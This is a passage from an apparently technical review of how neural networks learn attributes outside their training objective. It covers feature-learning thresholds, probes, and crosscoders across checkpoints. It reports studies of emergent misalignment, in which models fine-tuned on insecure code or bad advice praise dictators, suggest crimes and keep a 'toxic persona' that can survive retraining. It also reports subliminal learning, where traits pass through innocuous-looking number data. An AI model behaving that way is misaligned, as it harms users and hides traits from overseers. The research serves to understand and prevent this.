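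Some categories never appear at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of $K_o$ items that share $K_f$ features, hidden in a noisy dataset of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features. A shared feature is present with probability $p$ in the category's items, and the background probability is $q$. The network learns the category only if its *coherence*

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}$$

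is greater than 1. Suppose the shared features are always present in the category's items and present half the time elsewhere, so that the first fraction is 1. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items with 40 shared features has a coherence of 1.26, and the network learns it. With 30 of each, the coherence is 0.71, and the category stays lost in the noise however long training lasts.

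### Hidden directions that need enough data

A non-linear network can face a threshold even when the labels contain no noise. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, analysed data in which the label depends on only a few hidden directions in a high-dimensional input. They call some of these directions easy and others hard. (This has nothing to do with how hard the label is to compute once the direction is known.)

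Their main example of a hard direction is *phase retrieval*, where the label is $z^2$ and $z$ is an unknown weighted sum of the inputs. For any value of the label, $z$ is as likely to be negative as positive. Averaging the inputs that have a large label therefore gives roughly zero, and so does any other average weighted by the label. If the label were $z$ itself, the same average would point along the hidden direction.

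A single task can involve both easy and hard directions. If the label depends on $z_1$ and $z_2$ but doesn't change when they are swapped, their sum is generally an easy direction and their difference is a hard one.

Gradient descent starts to learn the easy directions within a fixed number of steps, however many inputs there are. Montanari and Wang proved that the weights stay almost uncorrelated with the hard directions over any fixed number of steps. After the easy phase, the gradient is small, and further progress depends on the curvature of the loss. If the loss curves downwards along a hard direction, the weights' small random component in that direction grows exponentially. With 5,000 inputs, that component starts at about $1/\sqrt{5000}\approx0.014$ of the length of the weight vector, so it takes a while to become noticeable.

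The downward curvature exists only with enough training examples. For phase retrieval with a single hidden unit and random starting weights, Montanari and Wang calculated a threshold of about 6.0 examples per input dimension, or about 6,000 examples for 1,000 inputs. The best known efficient algorithm needs only 0.5 per dimension, or 500 examples. Simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 inputs agreed well with the prediction. When the unit started from the best available estimate of the direction instead of random weights, it needed about a fifth as much data, so a unit with random weights needs much of its data to find the direction from scratch.

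This may also explain *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data long before it suddenly generalises. In one run with 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell at first while the test loss stayed near its starting value. The unit's weights aligned with the hidden direction only later, and the gap between training and test loss then disappeared. The closer the amount of data is to the threshold, the weaker the downward curvature and the longer the delay.

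Montanari and Wang proved their results about the curvature, but the claim that it determines what happens later in training rests on a heuristic argument and simulations.

The earlier hypothetical network that flags abnormal body temperatures has a similar problem. If fever and chill are equally common, the label depends on how far the temperature is from normal, not on whether it is high or low. The network has to find temperature among dozens of mixed-up readings without a simple correlation between temperature and the label to guide it. Once it does, a probe can tell fever from chill. This unintended attribute would appear late, perhaps abruptly, and only in a network trained on enough patients. More data would not make an attribute unrelated to the label appear, because no amount of data makes the loss curve downwards in that attribute's direction.

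### Simple statistics before complex ones

Nobody knows the hidden directions in real images in advance, so researchers have instead studied which statistical properties of the training data a network relies on at each stage of training.

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt built simplified copies of CIFAR-10. In the simplest copy, the images of each class matched the originals in their average and in the correlations between pairs of pixels but were otherwise random, so they looked like coloured fog. Two other copies came from image generators of increasing quality. Refinetti and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each copy, always from the same starting weights, and tested it on real photographs.

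One network was trained on artificial images that preserved only the averages and pairwise correlations of the CIFAR-10 photographs. For about the first 50 steps, it classified real photographs as well as a network trained on real ones. With the two more accurate sets of artificial images, the match lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Everything a network learns from CIFAR-10 in the first 50 steps could therefore come from averages and pairwise correlations alone. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, an earlier paper, similarly found that networks first learn what is essentially a linear classifier.

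In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones as training progressed. In one test, they changed the colours of a photograph of a dog to match the statistics of goldfish photographs. The grass became a darker green and the fur reddish, but the picture still clearly showed a dog.

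Belrose and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images the averages and pairwise correlations of a different class. Early in training, networks often labeled these images as that class. One type of network did so over 40% of the time after 1,024 steps, compared with 10% for guessing. By the end of training, the networks often chose that label less than 10% of the time. Network size made little difference to how these rates changed during training.

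Belrose and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers released many *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved during training. Belrose and colleagues generated nonsense text in which *tokens* (words or parts of words) had the right frequencies, or in which each token depended only on the one before it. The models' loss on this text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,024. It later fell again, apparently because the models had learned to pick up the statistics of a text while processing it.

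These tests measure what the networks do, not what a probe could read from them, so an attribute that seems to fade may still be encoded. Belrose and colleagues speculate that the models may partly forget the early statistics. But a late checkpoint may do worse on nonsense text because it looks for long-range connections that aren't there, while still encoding which token usually follows which. Similarly, an image network that classifies the reddish dog as a dog may still encode that it is reddish, even though it no longer bases its answer on the colour.

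### Following features through language-model training

Probes can track only attributes that someone has thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for attributes without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of *features*, only a few of which are active for any input. For an activation vector $x$, it computes the feature activations $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat x$:

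$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad \hat x=\sum_i f_i\,d_i+b'$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. The researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what those texts have in common.

Comparing checkpoints this way is awkward because autoencoders with different random starting weights learn partly different features (*Learning to Read Out*, 2026), so feature 12 at one checkpoint has no fixed counterpart at the next. A *crosscoder* avoids this problem by using a single list of features for all the checkpoints. It computes $f$ from the activations of every checkpoint together and gives each feature a separate direction $d_i^{c}$ for each checkpoint $c$. If the length of $d_i^{c}$ is close to zero at the first checkpoint and large at the second,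 the feature emerged between them.

Only the relative lengths of a feature's directions are meaningful, because multiplying the directions by ten and dividing the feature's activations by ten leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The features also depend on the crosscoder, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) warns against treating them as the network's true features.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) studies how three language models, each with about a billion parameters, learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. It applies crosscoders with 16,384 features to the models' middle layers. One of the models, Pythia, was about 50% accurate, which is chance, after 128 million tokens of training text. Its accuracy rose to over 90% after 4 billion tokens and stayed level until training ended at 286 billion.

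For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one. They then expressed the size of this effect at each of three checkpoints as a share of the total. Some of the Pythia features they describe are:

| What activates the feature | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
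| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", as a noun or part of a word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The features that matter early mostly detect particular words or fragments, while many of the later ones respond to whole grammatical categories. The features in the last two rows had most of their effect after accuracy levelled off, so a model can keep reorganising how it does a task without getting better at it. The activations of OLMo, another of the three models, also kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens, although its accuracy had mostly levelled off by 33 billion.

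However, a falling share doesn't mean that a feature has faded. If its effects at the three checkpoints are 2, 2 and 8, its share at the first is only 0.17, even though its effect hasn't declined. The shares also don't distinguish features that help from features that harm. Since a crosscoder gives each feature the same activation at every checkpoint, a detector that gradually broadens from one word to a category would probably look like a new feature replacing an old one.

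The early word detectors may also use leftover information that training did not create. A language model starts training with a different random vector for each token, so a probe could tell "-ans" from other tokens before the first step. By 1 billion tokens, training has made this information affect which verb the model chooses.

Other studies of checkpoints agree on the broad order. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also used crosscoders and found that most features begin to form around the same point in training, with more complex ones emerging later. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, used sparse autoencoders and report that concepts emerge at clear thresholds in training time and model size.

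This order fits the linear theory but doesn't show that the theory explains it. Complex features might appear late because their directions are weak, but they might also appear late because the model has to build them from simpler features or because the training text rarely requires them.

### Do attributes outside the objective follow the same timetable?

Grammatical number is not labeled in a language model's training data, but it helps the model predict the next word. Bayazit and colleagues selected features by their effect on verb agreement, so their timetable applies to attributes that are useful for the task and is little evidence about when other attributes appear.

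Dhar and colleagues tracked head pose in their face-identification networks. The error of their linear probe grew between 25,000 and 200,000 training steps. Because the layer was the same size throughout, this shows that pose became less linearly decodable, and not just that the network's behaviour changed.

Comparing only the start and end of training can be misleading when a probe's accuracy for an attribute rises and then falls. If accuracy goes from 60% to 80% and then to 55%, training suppressed the attribute by the definitions used so far, even though the network had learned it along the way.

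The simple linear model offers one explanation of a fall. If weight decay shrinks the weights at a rate $\kappa/\tau$, the equation for a direction's strength becomes

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt}=2a\,(s-\kappa-a)$$

so every direction behaves as if it were weaker by $\kappa$. With $\kappa=0.1$, a direction of strength 1 still grows to 0.9. But a direction unrelated to the target now loses half its strength in less than $3.5\tau$, instead of $500\tau$. Directions with a strength below 0.1 don't grow either. Leftover attributes would then fade on a schedule set by the weight decay, and could be mostly gone by the time the network learns its weakest useful directions.

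Timing alone can't show which training examples an attribute came from. For the boundary between fine and coarse texture, Konz and colleagues estimated how much each training image had contributed to the probe's predictions, removed the 10,000 most important ones and trained the networks again. The probe was just as accurate as before. Even if an attribute appears suddenly, then, it need not come from a few special examples. (The test for this attribute had only 20 images, so it could have missed a small change.)

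Finding when an unintended attribute becomes decodable requires training a new probe at every checkpoint, including the one before the first training step. Song and Shmatikov calculated similarity scores during training, but these scores can't show when race became decodable.

When an attribute correlates with the label, the label-only baseline has to be calculated separately for each checkpoint, from the labels the network predicts at that stage. In the earlier example, attribute $A$ holds for 80% of the inputs with $y=1$ and 40% of those with $y=0$. Suppose a probe can read only the network's predicted label, and the network is equally accurate on both classes. Until that accuracy passes 75%, the probe can do no better than the 60% it would get by always guessing that $A$ holds. At 90% accuracy, the probe scores 66%, and at 100% it scores 70%. A graph of the probe's accuracy would make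 $A$ seem to emerge well after the network had begun to learn its task, as if it were a more complex feature, although the network had learned nothing about $A$ except through $y$.

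## Language models: concepts from pre-training and traits from fine-tuning

Race is clearly outside the task of a gender classifier. The boundary is harder to draw for a language model, which learns to predict the next token of text on any subject. Its objective is defined only in terms of tokens, so the writer's age, mood and intentions are all unintended attributes. But they influence what people write, so a model that represents them can make better predictions.

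Developers train most language models in stages. *Pre-training* teaches the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Pre-training starts from random weights and has to build its features, whereas fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour just by making existing features more or less active.

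### Why text prediction rewards knowledge of the author

Let $c$ be the text so far, $w$ a possible next word, and $s$ a hidden property of the author or the situation. The best possible prediction is

$$p(w\mid c)=\sum_s p(s\mid c)\,p(w\mid c,s)$$

This averages the predictions for each value of $s$, weighted by that value's probability given the text so far. Suppose a pleased reviewer's next word is "great" 20% of the time and a displeased reviewer's 2% of the time. If the reviewer is 90% likely to be pleased, given the review so far, the best prediction is $0.9\times20\%+0.1\times2\%=18.2\%$. A model that gave each mood a 50% probability regardless of the text would predict 11%. This error would add only about 0.03 bits of log loss, but similar errors would recur throughout the training text.

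Anyone who knows the two rates can also calculate the probability of the mood from the prediction, since $(18.2-2)/(20-2)=0.9$. A model that gets such predictions right must therefore carry the reviewer's probable mood in its last layer. Mood shifts the odds of thousands of words, and a single feature can help predict all of them, although the model could in principle learn each word's odds separately for every kind of text.

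The argument gives no reason to represent a property that leaves the odds of the next word unchanged. If $p(w\mid c,s)$ is the same for every $s$, the prediction doesn't depend on the weights, because they add up to 1. One example is whether the text so far contains an odd number of letters. The text determines the answer exactly, but the answer hardly ever helps to predict the next word. A probe might find traces of it left over from the input, but there is no reason for training on text prediction to strengthen them. No model can encode a property that leaves no trace in the text, such as whether the author was sitting or standing.

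Training can reward a language model for representing a property early in a text, even when the property matters only for later words, because the model can use the activations it computed for earlier words when it predicts later ones.

### Predicting the data or only a summary of it

Different training objectives reward different attributes. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct its input, so keeping any detail lowers its loss, even if that detail doesn't help predict anything else. In *VJEPA*, Huang (2026) contrasts such models with joint embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict a representation of missing or future data instead of the data itself.

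Suppose an observation $x$ consists of a useful signal $S$ and irrelevant noise $N$. The information that a representation $Z$ carries about the observation splits into two parts:

$$I(x;Z)=I(S;Z)+I(N;Z\mid S)$$

A model that has to reconstruct $x$ benefits from increasing both. A JEPA can drop the noise from $Z$ without increasing its loss, provided that the noise doesn't help predict the future representation, but its objective doesn't force it to.

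Huang makes the same criticism of models that predict the next observation, including language models, but it applies less widely to them. If future noise can't be predicted from the past, the present representation can't contain any information about it, so the second part is zero whatever the model does. Representing irrelevant details therefore helps a next-word predictor only if those details are predictable.

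Huang tested several models on artificial observations of 20 numbers, which mixed a four-number signal with a distractor. Each model had to compress its input into four numbers. The table shows how much of the variance in the signal and the distractor a linear probe explained on new data when the distractor was strongest:

| Training objective | Signal | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the current observation | 50% | 62% |
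| Predict the next observation | 58% | 45% |
| Predict the next representation (JEPA) | 93% | 18% |
| Predict a distribution over the next representation (VJEPA) | 87% | 25% |

The models that predicted representations kept more of the signal and less of the distractor. However, Huang's theory assumes that the noise is unrelated to what the model predicts, whereas this distractor retained 90% of its value from one step to the next. More likely, the signal won out because it was even more predictable and four numbers left little room for both. If so, a distractor that was more predictable than the signal might have displaced it.

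In *World Modeling Through Spectral Alignment*, Molin, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an image encoder so that the similarities between its representations matched a chosen target, such as how close together two video frames were in time. The choice of target strongly affected which physical quantities a linear probe could recover. They also proved that the encoder ignores irrelevant details under certain conditions, but those conditions exclude a background or lighting that stays the same throughout a video. An author's identity, age and native language also stay the same throughout a text, so a model that predicted only summaries of text might still encode them.

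### Sentiment and board positions

In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict 82 million Amazon reviews one character at a time, without any sentiment labels, and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on that unit classified film reviews with about 92% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and using all the units was barely more accurate than using that one. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network generated positive or negative reviews, so it also used sentiment when generating text.

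Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Which moves are legal depends on the whole position, so if the argument is right, the model should represent the board. A probe with one hidden layer misidentified the contents of fewer than 2% of squares, compared with about 26% when the model had random weights, so the model had learned to encode the position. It also used the encoded position to predict moves. When the researchers changed the represented board, the predicted moves changed too, usually to ones that were legal on the altered board.

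Linear probes failed at first, misclassifying about a fifth of the squares. They succeeded when Neel Nanda and colleagues labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is Black, or if neither is true. Converting between the two sets of labels is therefore the same kind of problem as detecting whether exactly one of two units is on, which a linear probe can't do.

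### Probing for the user's age and gender

A chatbot user's age or education affects what they are likely to write next. Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on a version of LLaMA-2, an open language model, to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. They could also change the model's answers by shifting its activations in directions associated with a different kind of user, so the model used at least some of the information in those directions.

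The hard part is choosing a baseline, because the text may give the answer away. Suppose half the users are women, and 60% of all users mention something that reveals their gender, such as a pregnancy. A classifier that only looked for such words would be right about those users and half of the others:

$$0.6\times100\%+0.4\times50\%=80\%$$

A probe with 80% accuracy would then be well above the 50% from guessing the majority class, without showing that the model had inferred anyone's gender from subtler evidence. The fair comparisons are a classifier that sees only the words and the same probe on an untrained model.

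Chen and colleagues also used conversations that language models wrote while playing each kind of user. A model playing a 70-year-old may mention grandchildren and retirement more often than real 70-year-olds do. Probes could therefore be less accurate on real conversations, even if the chatbot represents real users' ages.

### How training on insecure code changes other answers

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things other than programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

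The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls that did not produce the effect, one with secure code and one with insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the change.

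In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. The model became broadly misaligned after training on any of the incorrect sets, but not after training on any of the correct ones. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, it suggested robbing a bank as a quick way to make money.

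Loss of earlier safety training can't be the whole explanation for why fine-tuning on incorrect answers makes a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Its misalignment score was 7% beforehand, from a few narrow topics such as suicide. After training on incorrect answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did.

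Reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, also produced the effect. The model writes its own answers and a grader scores them, so it has no misaligned examples to copy. Scores for wrong answers contain much less information than thousands of written examples, which suggests that the model needed little help to find a general way of behaving badly.

### Strengthening a persona that already exists

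The argument from text prediction offers an explanation. A model that has learned to predict what both villains and honest experts say needs to represent what kind of person is speaking. Suppose one author in 1,000 is malicious, and malicious authors are 100 times as likely as others to hide a flaw in their code. One hidden flaw raises the probability that the author is malicious from 0.1% to about 9%, and a second raises it to 91%. If the user has asked for flawed code for a class, both kinds of author would supply it, so the flaw is weak evidence of malice.

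Gradient descent can lower the loss in a similar way, though it doesn't carry out this calculation. Making a malicious persona active by default raises the probability of the flawed code. It also changes the answers to other questions, because the same persona affects them.

Wang and colleagues looked for such personas with a sparse autoencoder they had trained on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text. They selected the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning, then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona".

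Adding the feature's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature's average activity separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though the model's misalignment score was still zero.

This method favours old features because an autoencoder trained on pre-training text has no separate feature for a direction that fine-tuning creates. It would either represent that direction as a mixture of old features or miss it. The experiment on the original model is better evidence, because if adding a direction makes a model misaligned before any fine-tuning on bad data, the later layers must already have been able to turn that direction into misaligned answers.

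In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Adding single features to aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

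Nadaf avoided the autoencoder's bias by finding the directions before fine-tuning on bad data. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's activations on it came from the description. Nadaf extracted four directions from these differences in each of four unrelated subjects. The directions for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

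Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing random directions cut it only to 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4%.

However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn this narrow behaviour without the persona. When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%, so the fine-tuned model may have had other ways to produce it. The directions also came from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so they may not date from pre-training.

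*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives further evidence that a model's existing features survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model along an honesty direction taken from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another, so fine-tuning had not replaced that direction with an unrelated one.

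### Why the model learns the broader lesson

The persona explains how a model could become broadly misaligned, but not why fine-tuning on bad medical advice has this effect instead of teaching the model only to give such advice. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argue that training reaches the general solution, broad misalignment, more easily than the narrow one. They could train a narrowly misaligned model only by penalising changes to its answers on other subjects. For the same size of weight change, the general solution fitted the training data better, and random disturbances to the weights damaged it less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted towards the general solution.

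Gradient starvation could explain this. Suppose one unit of weight on a general "bad advice" direction raises the score of a bad medical answer four times as much as one unit on a "bad medical advice" direction. As with the strong and weak features in the earlier example, the general direction would contribute 16 times as much to the score. All the training questions are medical, so training never penalises the model for bad advice about money.

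Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning rate schedule. In most of their experiments with different models and datasets, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. No schedule produced a model that fitted the bad financial advice equally well but behaved much better elsewhere. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' argument, though they could reach only a small part of the possible solutions by changing the learning rate.

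### How reliable emergent misalignment is

The most systematic comparison so far found large differences between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, excluding questions on the same subject as the training data. They scored the change in each behaviour as a share of the possible increase. If the rate of a behaviour rises from 10% to 55%, for example, the score is $(0.55-0.10)/(1-0.10)=0.5$.

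The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same questions scored near zero, so the test questions did not cause the effect. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may have been incompetence.

The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may come from the training method. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In 48 of this model's 64 layers, LoRA left the part that passes information between tokens unchanged. They suggest this limited LoRA's effect, but they did not test that explanation. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

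Fine-tuning on insecure code, the original trigger, produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but it raised the discrimination score by 0.18. A model can therefore pass the standard test and still have changed in other ways. Models with identical misalignment rates often differed in which behaviours had changed, most of all in how much they deceived.

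The control with educational code doesn't always work either. When Nadaf fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model, insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for educational code. The first training step on insecure code shifted the model slightly more towards misaligned answers. But by a measure that ignores the size of the step, a step on ordinary chat data pushed more strongly in that direction than a step on either kind of code.

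Some of this misalignment may not require bad intentions from the people who wrote the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. Both the highest-voted and the lowest-voted answers made models broadly misaligned, though the lowest-voted ones had a larger effect. Malicious intent alone doesn't explain why the popular answers had any effect. Fine-tuning on them may have weakened the model's earlier safety training.

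Researchers also disagree about how much these experiments reveal about ordinary training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument that purely narrow datasets are unrealistic and that experimenters should mix in harmless data. In Wang and colleagues' mixed datasets, broad misalignment appeared once the share of bad answers reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject.

The effect can also persist after it seems to have disappeared. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on secure code. After 35 steps, its misalignment score was almost zero. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o model retrained on 10,000 harmless examples passed the standard test, then gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled the original coding data. Retraining may therefore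 only narrow the situations in which the persona becomes active.

### Traits transmitted through numbers

Emergent misalignment comes from training answers that are recognisably bad, but a model can also acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

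The effect generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that it depends on how the particular model's weights connect numbers with animals, rather than on a hidden reference to owls in the numbers that any model could detect.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about such cases. Let $\Delta$ be the small change that one training step makes to the teacher's weights, and let the student start with the weights the teacher had before that step. The matrix $J$ describes how much each output changes with each weight, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by approximately $J\Delta$. If the student takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

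$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\geq 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever inputs it trains on. Since $\Delta$ lowered the teacher's loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it the same.

A network with three weights shows why the starting point matters. For an input $x$, the main output is $awx$ and an auxiliary output is $bwx$. A teacher and a student both start with $a=1$, $w=1$ and $b=2$, and training on the main output raises the teacher's $w$ to 1.2. For $x=1$, the teacher's auxiliary output is then 2.4, while the student's is 2. Training the student to match the teacher's auxiliary output raises the student's $w$, which also moves its main output from 1 towards the teacher's 1.2.

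Another student starts with $w=-1$ and $b=-2$. Its auxiliary output is also 2, but gradient descent now makes $w$ more negative. This brings the auxiliary output closer to the teacher's but moves the main output from −1 further away from 1.2.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small image network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three auxiliary outputs. They trained only the teacher's digit outputs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They then trained the student to match only the teacher's auxiliary outputs, on images of random noise. The student recognised more than half of real handwritten digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. A student whose random starting weights differed from the teacher's did not acquire this ability.

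The theorem applies less directly to the language models. It covers one small training step rather than a whole run, and it assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas these students were trained on numbers sampled from them. The teacher in the owl experiment also had the same weights as the student and differed in its prompt.

### Is subliminal learning an artefact?

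Later experiments found that the effect in open-weight language models is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the animal experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and varied the *rank* of LoRA. For each original weight matrix $W_0$, LoRA learns two narrow matrices $B$ and $A$ and uses

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change and the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions it can have. In one set of runs, the student mentioned wolves in 1% of its answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before fine-tuning. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They also found no effect in Llama 3.1.

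The prompt mattered as much as the rank. The student's instructions during fine-tuning included the sentence "You are Qwen". At rank 32, wolves appeared in 50% of its answers when the test prompt included the same instructions, 20% when the instructions called the model ChatGPT, and 13% when there were no instructions.

Nief and colleagues then switched LoRA's changes on and off at individual tokens. For two other animals, keeping the changes only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the effect, and switching them off only there removed most of it.

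Two other accounts concern the numbers. As Nief and colleagues recount, one group proposed that raising the probability of a word such as "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers, because the model's outputs share a limited set of dimensions. Another group found that the effect depends on the few positions in the data where the teacher and an unprompted model would have chosen different tokens, and that it disappeared when those positions were excluded from training. These accounts are compatible, since a shift in a few numbers could be how the preference gets into the data. But neither explains why training changes the student's animal preference instead of just its numbers.

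Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Their evidence supports this for the open-weight models they tested, but the handwritten-digit experiment didn't use LoRA, and the theorem doesn't require it. The strongest results on language models came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

In the language-model cases, fine-tuning probably didn't create a new concept. Qwen already represented wolves and could express preferences, and fine-tuning added a trigger by connecting one such preference to a word in the instructions. Most of the evidence suggests that emergent misalignment is similar, with fine-tuning making an existing persona active in new situations. Pre-training, by contrast, can create new representations. The Othello model's representation of the board was far more accurate than anything a probe could find in a model with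 random weights, so training had built it.

The handwritten-digit student is harder to classify. It learned to recognise digits without training on any images of them, but this may not be a new ability, because its random hidden layers probably encoded differences between digits from the start. A linear classifier can identify about 92% of MNIST digits from the raw pixels, and a random layer with hundreds of units preserves much of that information. Before training, a probe on the student's hidden layers might therefore have identified digits at least as accurately as the trained student did. Training never adjusted the weights leading to the student's digit outputs. It changed the hidden layers until those fixed weights could use the differences between digits.

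## Whether an unwanted attribute can be kept out

Song and Shmatikov conclude that overlearning is "intrinsic" to some tasks, meaning that a network can't do the task without learning the attribute. If so, removing the attribute should always make the network worse at the task. A single network that does the task well and doesn't reveal the attribute would refute the claim for that task. Failed attempts to remove the attribute are weaker evidence for the claim, because a better method might succeed.

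### Two ways to censor a representation

*Censoring* means training a network so that its representation doesn't reveal a chosen attribute. In the adversarial version, a second network called the discriminator, $D$, tries to predict the attribute $s$ from the representation $z$, while the encoder $E$ and the classifier $C$ learn to predict the label and make the discriminator fail:

$$\min_{E,C}\;\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma\log p_D(s\mid z)-\log p_C(y\mid z)\bigr]$$

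The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the censoring. If the discriminator were always the best possible one, the encoder could raise its error only by removing information about $s$. In practice, training alternates between the two, and the encoder can also raise the error by changing how it encodes $s$. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for one race and −1 for another, and the discriminator has learned this code. If the encoder swaps the two values, the discriminator is always wrong, but a new probe can still read race perfectly.

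The information-theoretic version has no discriminator. It maximises

$$I(z;y)-\beta\,I(z;x)-\lambda\,I(z;s)$$

which rewards information about the label and penalises information about the input and the attribute. The last term is hard to measure directly, but since $z$ depends on $s$ only through the input,

$$I(z;s)=I(z;x)-I(z;x\mid s)$$

A representation can therefore reveal less about $s$ either by carrying less information overall or by carrying information that $s$ doesn't already supply. To encourage both, the method adds random noise to the representation and trains a decoder to rebuild the input from $z$ and $s$ together. Because the decoder already receives $s$, $z$ doesn't have to encode it.

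### What censoring removed

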